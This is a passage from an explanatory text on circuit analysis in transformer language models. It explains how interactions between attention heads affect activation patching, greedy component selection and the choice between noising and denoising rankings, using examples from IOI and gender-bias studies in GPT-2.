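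Grouping components reduces the number of subsets to measure. The seven functional groups of the IOI circuit have only 128 subsets, compared with 67 million for the individual heads, so a researcher could measure every interaction among the groups. But someone must first choose the groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute much of the clarity of the IOI results to Wang and colleagues having already sorted the heads by function, and propose automating that step. A group's joint effect can also hide interactions inside the group, such as redundancy between two of its heads.

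If only small sets interact strongly, a researcher can skip the rest of the expansion. Measuring the 26 heads individually and in pairs takes 352 runs for each prompt pair, and adding all the triples brings this to 2,952. The known joint effect provides a check on whether larger sets matter. All the interactions in the IOI circuit sum to −0.91, so if the interactions of the 325 pairs had a very different sum, larger sets would have to account for the difference. A match would be weaker evidence that larger sets don't matter, because their interactions could cancel.

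Other methods allow sets of any size but assume that only a few of the possible interactions are large. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, apply this assumption to language models. They mask many combinations of parts, record the outputs and infer a small set of interactions that reproduces them. ProxySPEX also assumes that when a set of parts has a large interaction, some of its smaller subsets usually interact too.

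The interactions that can be found depend on which combinations of components are tested. When any one of three heads is enough to produce the output, the single and pairwise noising effects are all zero, so a search that starts from the clean run and expands only sets that already show an effect would never find the redundancy. Corrupting a random half of the heads in each run would reveal it, because about one run in eight would corrupt all three. In a circuit with hundreds of moderate interactions, though, a search for a few large ones would give a misleadingly simple answer.

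### Choosing a set without dividing the credit

Often the researcher only needs to know which components are enough to produce an effect, not each component's share. Vig and colleagues compared two ways of choosing attention heads that carry gender bias in GPT-2 small. They either took the heads with the largest individual effects or used a greedy search, which at each step added the head that most increased the joint effect of the chosen set. The greedy search found ten heads whose joint effect matched that of all 144, and the first six it chose came from just two layers.

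Choosing ten heads greedily takes at most 1,395 patched runs per prompt, whereas there are about 770 trillion possible sets of ten. There are far more neurons than heads, so Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and added them 96 at a time. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them.

Such a result shows that a small set of components is sufficient, but the other components may still have effects. For example, ten heads could match the whole model partly because the set excludes heads that oppose the effect.

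Like any method that uses a single order, a greedy search also gives all the credit for two redundant heads to whichever it adds first. With denoising, which Vig and colleagues used, the search can completely miss an AND between two heads, because neither adds anything until the other is in the set. Trying pairs at each step would solve this for two heads, but not for three that have an effect only together.

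### When components need a single score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should use interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove them. They acknowledge that a truly modular description of a component would have to explain and control for its interactions, and that the only methods guaranteed to do this require a full search over combinations, which is infeasible for current models. Measured interactions are still useful without that search. A large mediated interaction suggests that a component's effect depends on the prompts, and a large cross-component interaction suggests that a ranking based on single effects may predict the effect of a group badly.

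Some tasks still need one number per component. An engineer who can keep only a quarter of a model's heads needs a ranking, and so does a researcher with time to examine only the top twenty. Interactions don't always make such a ranking unreliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of all the heads in several models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

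| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Year task | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Year task | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

For subject–verb agreement, both methods rank the components almost identically, so one score is enough. When the prompts differ more from each other, the choice of method can affect the ranking more than anything else does.

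This problem can go unnoticed in benchmarks. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs whose correct circuits they know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found that every mediated interaction was essentially zero in 99 of them. Testing a score on those 99 does not show how well it ranks components in cases where scores disagree.

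If a ranking is necessary and the two methods disagree, noising is the better choice when the plan is to remove components, and denoising when the plan is to insert their activations. If no specific intervention is planned, averaging the two scores is a defensible compromise. In the IOI measurements, L9H9 has the highest average, at 1.43, followed by three S-inhibition heads, name mover L10H0 and induction head L5H5, all between 0.55 and 0.61. L9H9 ranks only twelfth under noising, while L5H5 ranks nineteenth and the S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks 133rd under denoising.

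These averages rank heads but don't divide the total effect among them. For the 26 heads of the circuit, they sum to about 4.6, compared with a total effect of 3.68, because each average splits the effect between one head and a bypass that includes other heads. A researcher who uses them to choose a set of heads can measure the set's combined effect by patching all its members together, which takes one more run per prompt pair.
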